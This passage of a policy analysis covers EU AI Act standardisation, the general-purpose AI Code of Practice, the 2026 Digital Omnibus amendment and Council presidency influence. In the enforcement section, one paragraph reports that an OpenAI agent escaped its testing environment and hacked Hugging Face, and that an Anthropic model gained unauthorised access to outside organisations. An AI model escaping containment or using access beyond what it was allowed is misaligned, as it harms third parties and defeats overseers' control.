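| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Draft; German enquiry closed 7 October |

The risk management draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, almost fifteen months after its due date. The Commission took about three months to approve the quality management standard. If it approves the risk management standard as quickly, providers could rely on that standard from early July 2027, five months before the requirements apply to stand-alone systems. Lawmakers had already postponed the start date of those requirements in 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives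 the late standards as one reason.

Work on one standard can also delay another. In February 2026, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. By July, the committee had split the three subjects into separate documents, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The risk management draft still refers to the combined document for some of its requirements.

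### Acceptable risk in the draft standard

Article 9 sets no limit on acceptable risk, and lawmakers left that question to the standards committee. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the committee's draft of May 2026, "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead directs providers to set their own objective criteria.

The draft adds a procedure. The company adopts a policy for setting its criteria, then sets them for individual risks and for the system as a whole. It estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, applies safeguards in an order of preference, and compares the remaining risk with its criteria. It keeps the results in a risk management file that an authority can inspect.

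Suppose two companies sell CV-screening tools, and both tools reject 40% of applicants without career breaks and 44% of equally qualified applicants with them. If the first company has decided to accept a gap of at most two percentage points and the second a gap of at most five, the first must keep working on its tool while the second can start selling. Both may have followed the procedure correctly. To stop the second company, an authority would have to show that the company's criterion was not objective, or that the system breaches the Act despite the presumption of conformity. The draft's annexes on fundamental rights and on objective evidence for the criteria are "informative", meaning they are guidance, not requirements.

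Under the draft, providers are also to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", defined as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This is close to the outcome Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared, in which the current practice of large companies becomes the benchmark.

The draft is stricter on foreseeable misuse than a literal reading of the Act, because it requires criteria for acceptable risk under misuse as well as in intended use. The maker of the CV tool would therefore have to decide whether it can accept the risk that a hospital uses the rankings to dismiss nurses.

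The draft's scope has also narrowed. In February 2026 ETUC described it as covering effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The scope of the May draft mentions only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which gives the company less reason to consider what happens when every hospital in a region uses its tool.

The Commission still has to decide whether the finished standard is good enough. Its checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a standard that lets every provider choose its own level of acceptable risk is hard to reconcile with that. But the Commission accepts that it must not interfere with technical content that meets the law. If it rejects the standard, it can write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill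 gaps caused by the delay.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). They published a first draft in November 2024 and two more by March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late (Jackson, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025) and three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply.

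The chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all model developers under Article 53. The third chapter, Safety and Security, contains ten commitments for the few developers whose models have systemic risk. Signatories agree to write a framework for managing systemic risk, identify and analyse the risks of each model, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They also agree to adopt safeguards, protect the model against theft, report to the AI Office, and track serious incidents.

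The list of risks that every signatory must assess became shorter during the drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The final Code names four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion in deciding which ones count. For example, a bias against career breaks might count if it spread from one model into hundreds of recruitment tools. The first draft would have required the developer to assess large-scale discrimination regardless.

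The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were both involved in the 2023 dispute over binding rules, have also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must therefore show compliance with the Act by other means. The benefit of signing is less certain than that of following a harmonised standard, because a code gives no presumption of conformity. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories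 released* (2025) that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Model evaluation under the Code

Article 55 does not require developers to let outsiders test their models, because Spain dropped that requirement from its draft in November 2023.

The Code of Practice restored the requirement for outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests, unless the model is about as safe as one already evaluated this way or the company searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The methods the Code describes range from question sets and red-teaming to studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. It also says that evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to the model.

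Kaplan's complaint has some force because the experts put back a duty that negotiators had taken out. A defender of the Code could reply that the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that outside testing had become part of the state of the art by 2025. The Code is also formally voluntary, but in practice the AI Office will probably compare a company that refuses to sign with those that did.

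Like the draft standard, the Code leaves the most consequential decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and may release a model only if the model meets them. The AI Office can ask for the signatory's reasoning, but no official text sets the acceptable level of risk.

Some of the Code's commitments have needed further explanation. Commitment 8 requires a company to make named people responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns it into a checklist. Developers may now need to read such a report as well as the Act and the Code to understand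 their duties.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received one. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency and went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

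Two incidents that summer made the safety requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent requests about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Code requires external evaluation but Article 55 does not, so the Code already influences what the AI Office asks.

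Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, perhaps partly because its duties apply to models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on sale yet. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Commission could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

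### The case for and against delegation

The best argument for delegation is that national officials and members of Parliament had no particular expertise in testing whether a language model could help with cyberattacks, and any test they wrote into the Act in 2023 would probably have been out of date by 2026. Delegation can also prevent a poor fit between the standards and the Act. The Commission rejected an existing international standard for AI management because its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. The new draft standard for risk management excludes risks to the company, which keeps the focus on the people a system might harm.

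Speed is a weaker argument for leaving the details out of the Act, at least where standards are concerned. Lawmakers took less than 32 months to get from the Commission's proposal to the political agreement, while CEN and CENELEC took 38 months to get from the Commission's request to the first standard. The Code took eight months from its first draft, probably because 13 experts could settle the wording without a vote of national bodies. The Code should also be easier to revise.

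That speed reduced democratic control, since Parliament had no vote on the Code. Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard, but only after the Commission has published the reference to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep that reference. Because Parliament can veto changes to the compute threshold, it has more say over which models developers must evaluate than over what the evaluation involves.

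Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group behind the complaint to the European Ombudsman, argued that a few large companies dominate the standards committee. The Commission replied that the work requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a fair defence of their role in choosing a test method, but it does not justify giving them a large say in how much discrimination is acceptable. When opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

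An association of small businesses leads the working group that drafts the risk management standard, and the EU pays for trade unions and consumer groups to participate. But the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives on average €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields, and the environmental coalition seems mostly to follow the AI work without taking an active part. A company that can assign an engineer to each draft has an advantage that a count of committee members doesn't show.

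The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful, but the Commission should encourage more openness while standards are being drafted. The public still cannot see the committee's minutes and agendas. Anyone may comment on a draft during the enquiry, although DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management.

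Lawmakers could have delegated only the test methods and set the limits themselves. For a few high-risk uses, an annex to the Act could have set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap in error rates between groups. The Commission could then have updated the annex subject to Parliament's veto, as it can with the compute threshold. But the negotiators had only three days in December 2023, and agreeing on such figures would have taken months for each use.

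## The 2026 amendment and the postponed high-risk requirements

In November 2025 the high-risk requirements were due to take effect in less than nine months, and companies still had no finished standard to follow. On 19 November the Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the requirements and loosen several other rules. According to the Council of the EU, the proposal responded to a call by EU leaders in October 2024 to act on two reports about Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The amendment went through the same procedure as the original law, but negotiators agreed on it in under six months.

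### How the August deadline changed the bargaining

Negotiators compare any offer with what happens if they refuse it. Failed talks in 2023 would have left the EU with no AI law, but failure in 2026 would have left the existing law unchanged, and its requirements for the uses listed in Annex III would have applied from 2 August.

Suppose the strictness of the law runs from 0 (no law) to 100, with the 2024 Act at 80. Each government accepts any text closer to its own preference than the outcome if negotiations fail.

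| Government's preference | Accepts, if failure means no law | Accepts, if failure means the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 80 |
| 90 | 0 to 100 | 80 to 100 |

If failed negotiations would leave no law at all, the government at 30 can hold out for a mild text, and the government at 90 has to accept what it can get. In 2026, failure would have left the 2024 Act in place, so the government at 90 could refuse any weakening and wait for the high-risk requirements to apply in August. In principle, delay therefore favoured whoever preferred the 2024 text.

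Hardly any government tried to use this advantage to keep the old dates. On 25 February 2026, member states told the presidency that they wanted a quick agreement. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland favoured "the original timetable", which could mean the Act's dates or the Commission's new ones. Even if they meant the Act's dates, these four countries could not have blocked a text on their own, because they have less than a quarter of the EU's population.

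The deadline had a different effect, strengthening Parliament's bargaining position. By late April, nearly everyone needed a postponement and Parliament seemed willing to let the date pass, so it could ask for something in return for agreeing to the delay.

Negotiators also had to reach a deal well before 2 August. After they did so on 7 May, lawyers had to check the text, both institutions had to vote, and the EU had to publish the law before it could enter into force. It entered into force 81 days after the deal. At that pace, any deal after 13 May would have come too late.

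### From the Danish questions to the two mandates

Denmark held the presidency when the proposal arrived. Three weeks later it sent governments the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note for the AGS on 15 December* (2025). The note was for the Antici Group on Simplification (AGS), which is made up of national diplomats, whereas the telecommunications working party had handled the original Act.

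The Commission wanted the start dates of the high-risk requirements to depend on the availability of standards and other support. The requirements would apply to the uses in Annex III six months after the Commission decided that enough support existed, and to AI in products twelve months after. Without that decision, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Denmark's four questions were whether governments agreed that more time was necessary, whether they liked this mechanism, how long the extension should be, and whether products should have a separate date. It accepted that many governments were probably still analysing the proposal, but asked anyway because the matter was urgent.

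Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January and hoped for a mandate by March or April, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*. Cyprus circulated a first draft at the end of the month, and governments responded with 226 pages of comments. Several disliked the Commission's power to start the requirements early. Greece suggested that the requirements apply to all high-risk systems from December 2027, and Czechia suggested August 2028. Austria wanted fixed dates with a delay in fines.

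Cyprus settled on the same two fixed dates that the Commission had proposed as a last resort. Parliament also chose fixed deadlines, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. Fixing the dates took a decision away from the Commission but probably made little difference to when the requirements start. The Commission is unlikely to approve the risk management standard before July 2027, and six months after that is January 2028, later than the Commission's own final date. The requirements could have started earlier only if the Commission had accepted guidelines or other aids in place of the standard.

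The second Cypriot draft, in February, dealt mainly with the AI Office. The first draft had required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but the second only allowed it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. France and Spain had asked for a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people. Stieffatre's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* reports that the third draft, of 5 March, still had no such ban. Eight days later, the ambassadors approved a mandate that included one.

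Parliament's committees voted on 18 March and the full Parliament the following week. The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026). The first trilogue took place on 26 March, and by 17 April officials had agreed on most of the text.

### The dispute over product laws

The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but not to those under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws in Section A to Section B. It argued that manufacturers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules, at extra cost and with no gain in safety.

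The Cypriot presidency objected that these sectors would then be largely exempt "in the foreseeable future". Parliament's text allowed the Commission to carry the Act's requirements over into the sector laws but set no deadline. For a patient with an AI-controlled medical device, protection under those requirements would have depended on when the Commission acted.

In its note of 17 April, the presidency asked the ambassadors how much they would concede to Parliament. It suggested a narrower definition of "safety component", guidelines on combining procedures, and a mechanism for switching off requirements of the Act that a sector law already covers. Another option was to move some laws, such as the one on machinery. On 22 April the ambassadors almost unanimously opposed moving any law but were flexible about the classification of products (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries take position on AI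 Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*).

The trilogue of 28 April failed. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), written two days later, the presidency called its offer "very generous" and recalled that Parliament had briefly seemed about to accept it. Parliament had then asked for another meeting. The presidency now gave ambassadors a choice of four options:

- **A:** keep the existing offer.
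- **B:** require the Commission to use the switch-off mechanism by August 2027, and add quality management to the requirements it could limit.
- **C:** extend the mechanism further, to most of the duties of providers and others in the supply chain.
- **D:** move the machinery law to Section B.

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal by the next morning. The final law combines C and D. It also gives Parliament a veto over the switch-off mechanism, because the Commission must use delegated acts instead of the implementing acts the presidency had offered. Parliament got only one of the twelve laws it wanted to move, but two weeks earlier the ambassadors had been unwilling to move any.

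The August 2026 deadline probably helped Parliament here, even though the requirements for AI in products were not due until August 2027. Lawmakers could have postponed the Annex III date in a short separate law and argued about machinery afterwards. Because both subjects were in one proposal, a dispute about the product requirements could delay the postponement that companies needed in 2026. Parliament was also under pressure, since it risked blame for a missed deadline, but the Council's papers show the ambassadors being asked for more concessions each time.

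For example, a factory robot might use AI to stop its arm when it detects a worker's hand. Under the 2024 Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet Article 9 and the other high-risk requirements directly. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law. These must provide a "consistent" level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the robot will have to meet the ordinary machinery rules but not the Act's requirements.

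The new definition of "safety component" affects the products that remain in Section A. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only comfort, efficiency or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, the definition therefore covers software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that predicts which floor will be busy. Parliament's version would have excluded comfort and efficiency functions unless their failure "directly" created a risk, which would have given manufacturers more room to argue that their AI was excluded.

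A late change narrowed the high-risk category further than the presidency's April text had. Under both versions, an AI component makes a product high-risk only if the product needs assessment by an outside body. Under the April text, assessments required solely for reasons such as radio interference did not count, but those required for cybersecurity did. The final text no longer counts cybersecurity, so a connected product that needs outside assessment only for cybersecurity is no longer high-risk.

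Negotiators dropped another of the presidency's offers, a new paragraph in Article 9, and the amendment left that article, which covers risk management, unchanged. The paragraph would have let providers leave out any risk "manifestly not posed by the intended purpose" of their system. The presidency's example was a machine part that hardly affects fundamental rights, so the paragraph may no longer have been needed once machinery moved to Section B.

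### What each institution wanted

The table sets out the main points, based on the Council of the EU's negotiating table of 17 April and the final law. Only the final column shows what applies now.

| Point | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk requirements | When support is available; at the latest 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Fixed at those two dates | Fixed at those two dates | Fixed at those two dates |
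| AI literacy | Commission and states encourage companies | Same, with common objectives | Companies must support its improvement | Companies must support its development |
| Product laws | No move | No move; guidelines on overlaps | All move to Section B | Machinery moves; Commission can limit overlapping duties for the rest |
| Safety component | No change | No change | Narrower | Narrower, unless failure endangers health and safety |
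| Registration of exempted systems | Abolished | Kept | Kept | Kept, with less information |
| AI Office's control of systems built on their developer's own model | Exclusive | Exclusive, with more exceptions | Shared with national authorities | Exclusive, with exceptions and a duty to answer national requests |
| Nudification apps | No ban | Ban, including child sexual abuse material | Ban on sexual images made without consent | Ban on both |

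The Council was stricter than the Commission on registration, on the new ban, and on when companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to check their systems for bias. The 2024 Act allowed such processing only where strictly necessary, and the Commission proposed to loosen this to "necessary". Cyprus restored the stricter test in its first draft. Many governments still found it too loose, and Portugal wanted companies to consult the data protection authority every time. Only Sweden supported the Commission's text without reservation.

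The final law still requires strict necessity but extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers of other systems. This loosens data protection, though it could improve safety. A hospital that suspects that its CV-screening tool marks down disabled applicants may now, as a last resort, use health data to check.

### The AI literacy duty

Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's general approach included a general duty on AI literacy. Parliament added one in June 2023, and a version of it became Article 4 of the Act. Article 4 required every company that develops or uses AI to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy (quoted in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy deployer obligations 2026*). The duty has applied since February 2025 and covers AI of every risk level.

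In the amendment, the Commission proposed to lift this duty from companies and have governments encourage training instead. It argued that a uniform obligation did not suit every company and burdened small ones. Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to shift at least part of the task to the member states and the Commission, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted companies to keep it. The Council followed the Commission's proposal in its mandate and added a reminder that the training rules for high-risk systems still applied.

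Parliament kept the AI literacy duty binding but made it easier to meet, and officials agreed on nearly the same wording before the second trilogue. Companies must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Previously, a hospital could have been in breach if its recruiters still did not understand the CV-screening tool and it could reasonably have done more, whereas now a short online course might be enough.

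Article 26 of the Act is stricter about the tool's overseers, requiring them to be competent and trained, but it is one of the postponed requirements. Until December 2027, the weakened Article 4 is the only rule in the Act that requires the hospital to do anything about its recruiters' training.

### Registration and the AI Office

Under the original Article 6, a provider that considers its listed system exempt from the high-risk requirements must register it in the EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration duty, but among the governments that commented, only France explicitly agreed.

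The final law keeps registration but removes two items from the form, including the summary of why the system is not high-risk. The maker of the program that sorts applications must still state which exemption it relies on, but journalists and competitors will not see its reasoning. An authority can still ask for the full assessment. The company saves little, since it has to write that assessment anyway.

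The argument over the AI Office was about who should supervise an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the model inside it. The Office would be responsible if OpenAI sold a recruitment assistant built on its own model, but a national authority would be responsible if a small company built a CV-screening tool on OpenAI's model. Parliament feared gaps in supervision if the Office did nothing, and wanted national authorities to be able to step in.

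The Council kept the Office's exclusive control but excluded systems supplied by police, border authorities and financial institutions, among others. In the final law, a national authority can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. When it investigates, it can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. This gives large developers a single supervisor, and how well the supervision works depends heavily on whether the Office has enough staff.

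The amendment also strengthened the requirements for companies to cooperate with each other, which had been disputed since 2022. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, disclose the system's known limits and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out such a change. Authorities can now fine companies that do not cooperate.

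### The ban on nudification apps

The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. It became a priority after users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexual deepfakes within days in early 2026, according to Koever (2026) in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The amendment set 2 December 2026 as the ban's start date.

The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling either a system intended for this purpose or a general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material. The recitals mention filtering training data, training the system to refuse, and checking its output as safeguards. People who use a system professionally to make such material also break the ban,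 but private users do not, because the Act does not count them as deployers.

Both mandates had required "effective" safeguards, but negotiators softened this to "adequate" in the trilogues. No filter stops every attempt, and a provider might have read "effective" as requiring one that does. The recitals tie "adequate" to the state of the art and to safeguards that demonstrably work, which gives authorities something to check. The softer rule still partly restores Parliament's proposed duty on developers of generative models to prevent illegal output, which negotiators dropped in 2023. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance sees a possible loophole in the rule's restriction to identifiable people.

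### Did the amendment weaken protection or only buy time?

The European Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It was published on 24 July, "at the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that the EU only gained time. Raposo considers the high-risk requirements excessive and wanted lawmakers to cut them. The European consumer organisation BEUC makes the opposite complaint in Koever's report, saying that the special treatment of machinery weakens consumer protection and that the Commission can now take more products out of the Act without a new law.

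For systems in Annex III, Raposo is mostly right about the text. The maker of the CV-screening tool will face the same Articles 9 and 14 in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. BEUC's case concerns products, and it has a point there, but "back door" overstates it because the Commission can switch off a requirement only where a sector law protects people at least as well, and either Parliament or the Council can veto its decision. Still, the Commission is the first to judge whether the two sets of rules are equivalent.

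Both views omit the effect of postponement on products already on sale. The Act exempts a high-risk system that reaches the market before the requirements apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment moved that cut-off along with the start date. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, whereas under the old dates it would have had to comply from launch. Under the recitals, one unit sold before the cut-off exempts later units of the same model. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

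Most software changes often, so many exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

The postponement also gave companies a reason to doubt the new dates, which are fixed in law just as the old ones were. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that waited were proved right. If the risk management standard is delayed again, companies that are not ready in autumn 2027 can cite this postponement as a precedent when they ask for more time.

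## Presidencies, large states, companies or events: competing explanations

The AI Act's requirements changed under nearly every presidency that handled them. That alone is weak evidence that the presidencies caused the changes, because a text can change during a country's term for unrelated reasons.

### A test for the presidency's influence

A change to the text counts here as a presidency's own doing only if it meets three conditions. It must have moved the text towards the position that the government holding the presidency held before its term. It must have been unlikely under a different presidency. And the influence of another actor, such as a large state, the Commission or a company, must not explain it equally well.

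The treatment of national security shows why the first condition is not enough. The Commission's proposal exempted only military systems. In the Council of the EU's table of comments from autumn 2021, nine governments asked it to exempt national security as well, and the final Act does. Four of the nine, France, Czechia, Spain and Belgium, later held the presidency. Czechia held it when ministers adopted the general approach, Spain when negotiators reached the deal, and Belgium when the Council gave its final approval. Whichever of these presidencies a researcher credits with the law, it appears to have got the exemption it asked for.

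Negotiators settled the content of the AI Act under Spain's presidency, six months before the Act was signed in June 2024 under Belgium's. The note for the formal adoption, the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dates from 15 May, also within Belgium's term. Studies that date a law by its signature would therefore credit Belgium, and would measure how well a deal reached under Spain suited Belgium. Belgium's main contribution was to keep the deal together. When it presented the final text in January, France and Germany reportedly wanted to return to the issue of general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*.

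### France, Czechia and Spain in the chair

For France in 2022, the clause that lets providers balance conflicting requirements comes closest to passing the test, because it began as a French comment and only Denmark made a related request. The limits on risk management in Article 9 matter much more, but the released comments contain no French request for them, so it is unknown whether they meet even the first condition.

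France's draft on general-purpose AI is puzzling because it went against the position France expressed in writing before and after its presidency. In 2021 the French delegation complained that the definition of "provider" might cover open-source development. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed direct duties for developers, including those that publish open-source software. In November 2023 France opposed binding rules for models.

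France's position may have been different in the spring of 2022. Cédric O, then secretary of state for digital affairs, told a conference in New York that year that "we need more regulation", according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The remark was general, but it suggests that the government had less to protect than it did a year later, when O was lobbying for the new French developer Mistral.

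The French draft of 2022 covered general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the joint paper of 2023 called for the law to focus on such systems and their uses rather than on the models inside them. French officials could therefore claim some consistency, although the 2022 duties would have fallen largely on the companies that trained the models.

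The simplest explanation is that the French presidency was responding to other governments rather than pursuing a French interest. Many governments had reacted to Slovenia's exclusion of general-purpose AI, and the French text reversed it. In its 2021 comments, Estonia had already cited GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, as an example of a system with many potential purposes. If this explanation is right, another presidency would probably have produced a similar text.

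In 2021 Czechia doubted that the EU needed one AI law for all sectors, and wanted any such law to set only minimum requirements. It also wanted a definition of AI that left out simple programs and statistical methods. Its first draft as Council presidency in 2022 refocused the definition on machine learning and "knowledge-based approaches", according to Agence Europe's July 2022 report, *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s*.

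That was a move towards the Czech position, but it was hardly a Czech achievement. Ten other governments in the 2021 table had criticised the definition's breadth or tried to narrow it, and Portugal called the result "absurdly vague". Ireland raised the same concern in a supplementary table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). Just before its presidency, Czechia itself wrote the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which described the complaint as common.

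The wider rule in Article 9 for providers that already manage risks under their sector's law is a better candidate, because it grew out of Czechia's own 2021 comment.

The Czech decision to leave the duties for general-purpose AI to a later Commission act does not look like a national preference. In the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), Czech companies and academics criticised their own government's text. They worried that it left important questions to later acts. They understood that the government wanted a general approach by the end of the year, and asked it to put the quality of the text before the number of proposals it concluded.

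If haste was the reason, the Czech presidency did shape the text, but through its deadline rather than any view of AI. The three conditions do not cover this kind of influence, because a presidency in a hurry can postpone or weaken a rule it has no opinion about.

In 2021, Spain wanted to spare developers of general-purpose and open-source systems any responsibility for foreseeable misuse, which it considered "impossible to cover" for models that many other companies would use. In 2023, its presidency proposed outside testing and audits for the most capable models, then withdrew both proposals in November. This brought the text somewhat closer to Spain's 2021 position, but opposition from France, Germany and Italy better explains the withdrawal. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* noted shortly before the ambassadors met on 1 December that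 the three countries still did not support Spain's approach.

Spain's programme is too vague to judge the outcome against. According to Agence Europe, Spain promised in May 2023 that the law would protect fundamental rights and not "undermine innovation", which fits almost any outcome. Spain was more specific about timing, and Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act* describes a deal before the end of 2023 as its aim. Spain had also set up the EU's first AI supervisory agency and was preparing the EU's first regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new systems, so finishing the law would have helped its reputation.

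Spain's national interest is easier to see in predictive policing, software that forecasts who will commit a crime. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from ambassadors' meetings and interviewed attendees. They report that only Spain and the Netherlands admit to using such software. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador called it "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and the final text allows it under human oversight. But Ireland, Czechia and Finland also resisted a complete ban the next month, and Parliament, not the Council, had asked for one.

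| Change | Towards the chair's earlier position? | Unlikely under another chair? | No other good explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing of requirements (France) | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Limits on risk management (France) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Duties for general-purpose AI (France) | Probably not | No | No |
| Narrower definition of AI (Czechia) | Yes | No | No |
| Wider rule on sector risk management (Czechia) | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
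| No full ban on predictive policing (Spain) | Yes | No | No |
| Lighter duties for models (Spain) | Partly | No | No |

Two modest changes may reflect a presidency's own preferences, but the released documents are not enough to settle the most important case. On this evidence, presidencies shifted the AI Act very little towards what they wanted, and their deadlines probably affected it more.

### What ChatGPT changed

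National officials discussed France's articles on general-purpose AI in May 2022, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported, and the ambassadors approved the Council's rules 12 days before ChatGPT was released. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary on the 2026 amendment, is therefore wrong to credit the release with bringing general-purpose AI into the Act.

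Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* makes the more defensible argument that lawmakers, under enormous time pressure, added a section on models to a nearly finished law without adapting its risk categories, which the Commission had designed for a world without generative AI. Parliament's Article 28b, which applied to models regardless of their use, fits this account.

Without ChatGPT, negotiators would still have had to deal with the Council's rules on general-purpose systems in high-risk uses. They seem much less likely to have created separate rules for models, with a top tier for the most capable. But Parliament had not settled its position when ChatGPT appeared, so nobody can be sure what it would have written.

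The release increased the demand for rules, but it also gave more European companies a reason to resist strict ones. European developers such as Aleph Alpha raised millions in the excitement that followed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry in April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering the technology so widely.

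### Lobbying by American and European companies

The evidence on American lobbying is mostly meeting counts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, calculated that 66% of the meetings members of Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Its March 2024 report gives 78% for the Commission, perhaps because it covers the whole year. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents to argue that the large technology companies had privileged access in the last stages of the talks.

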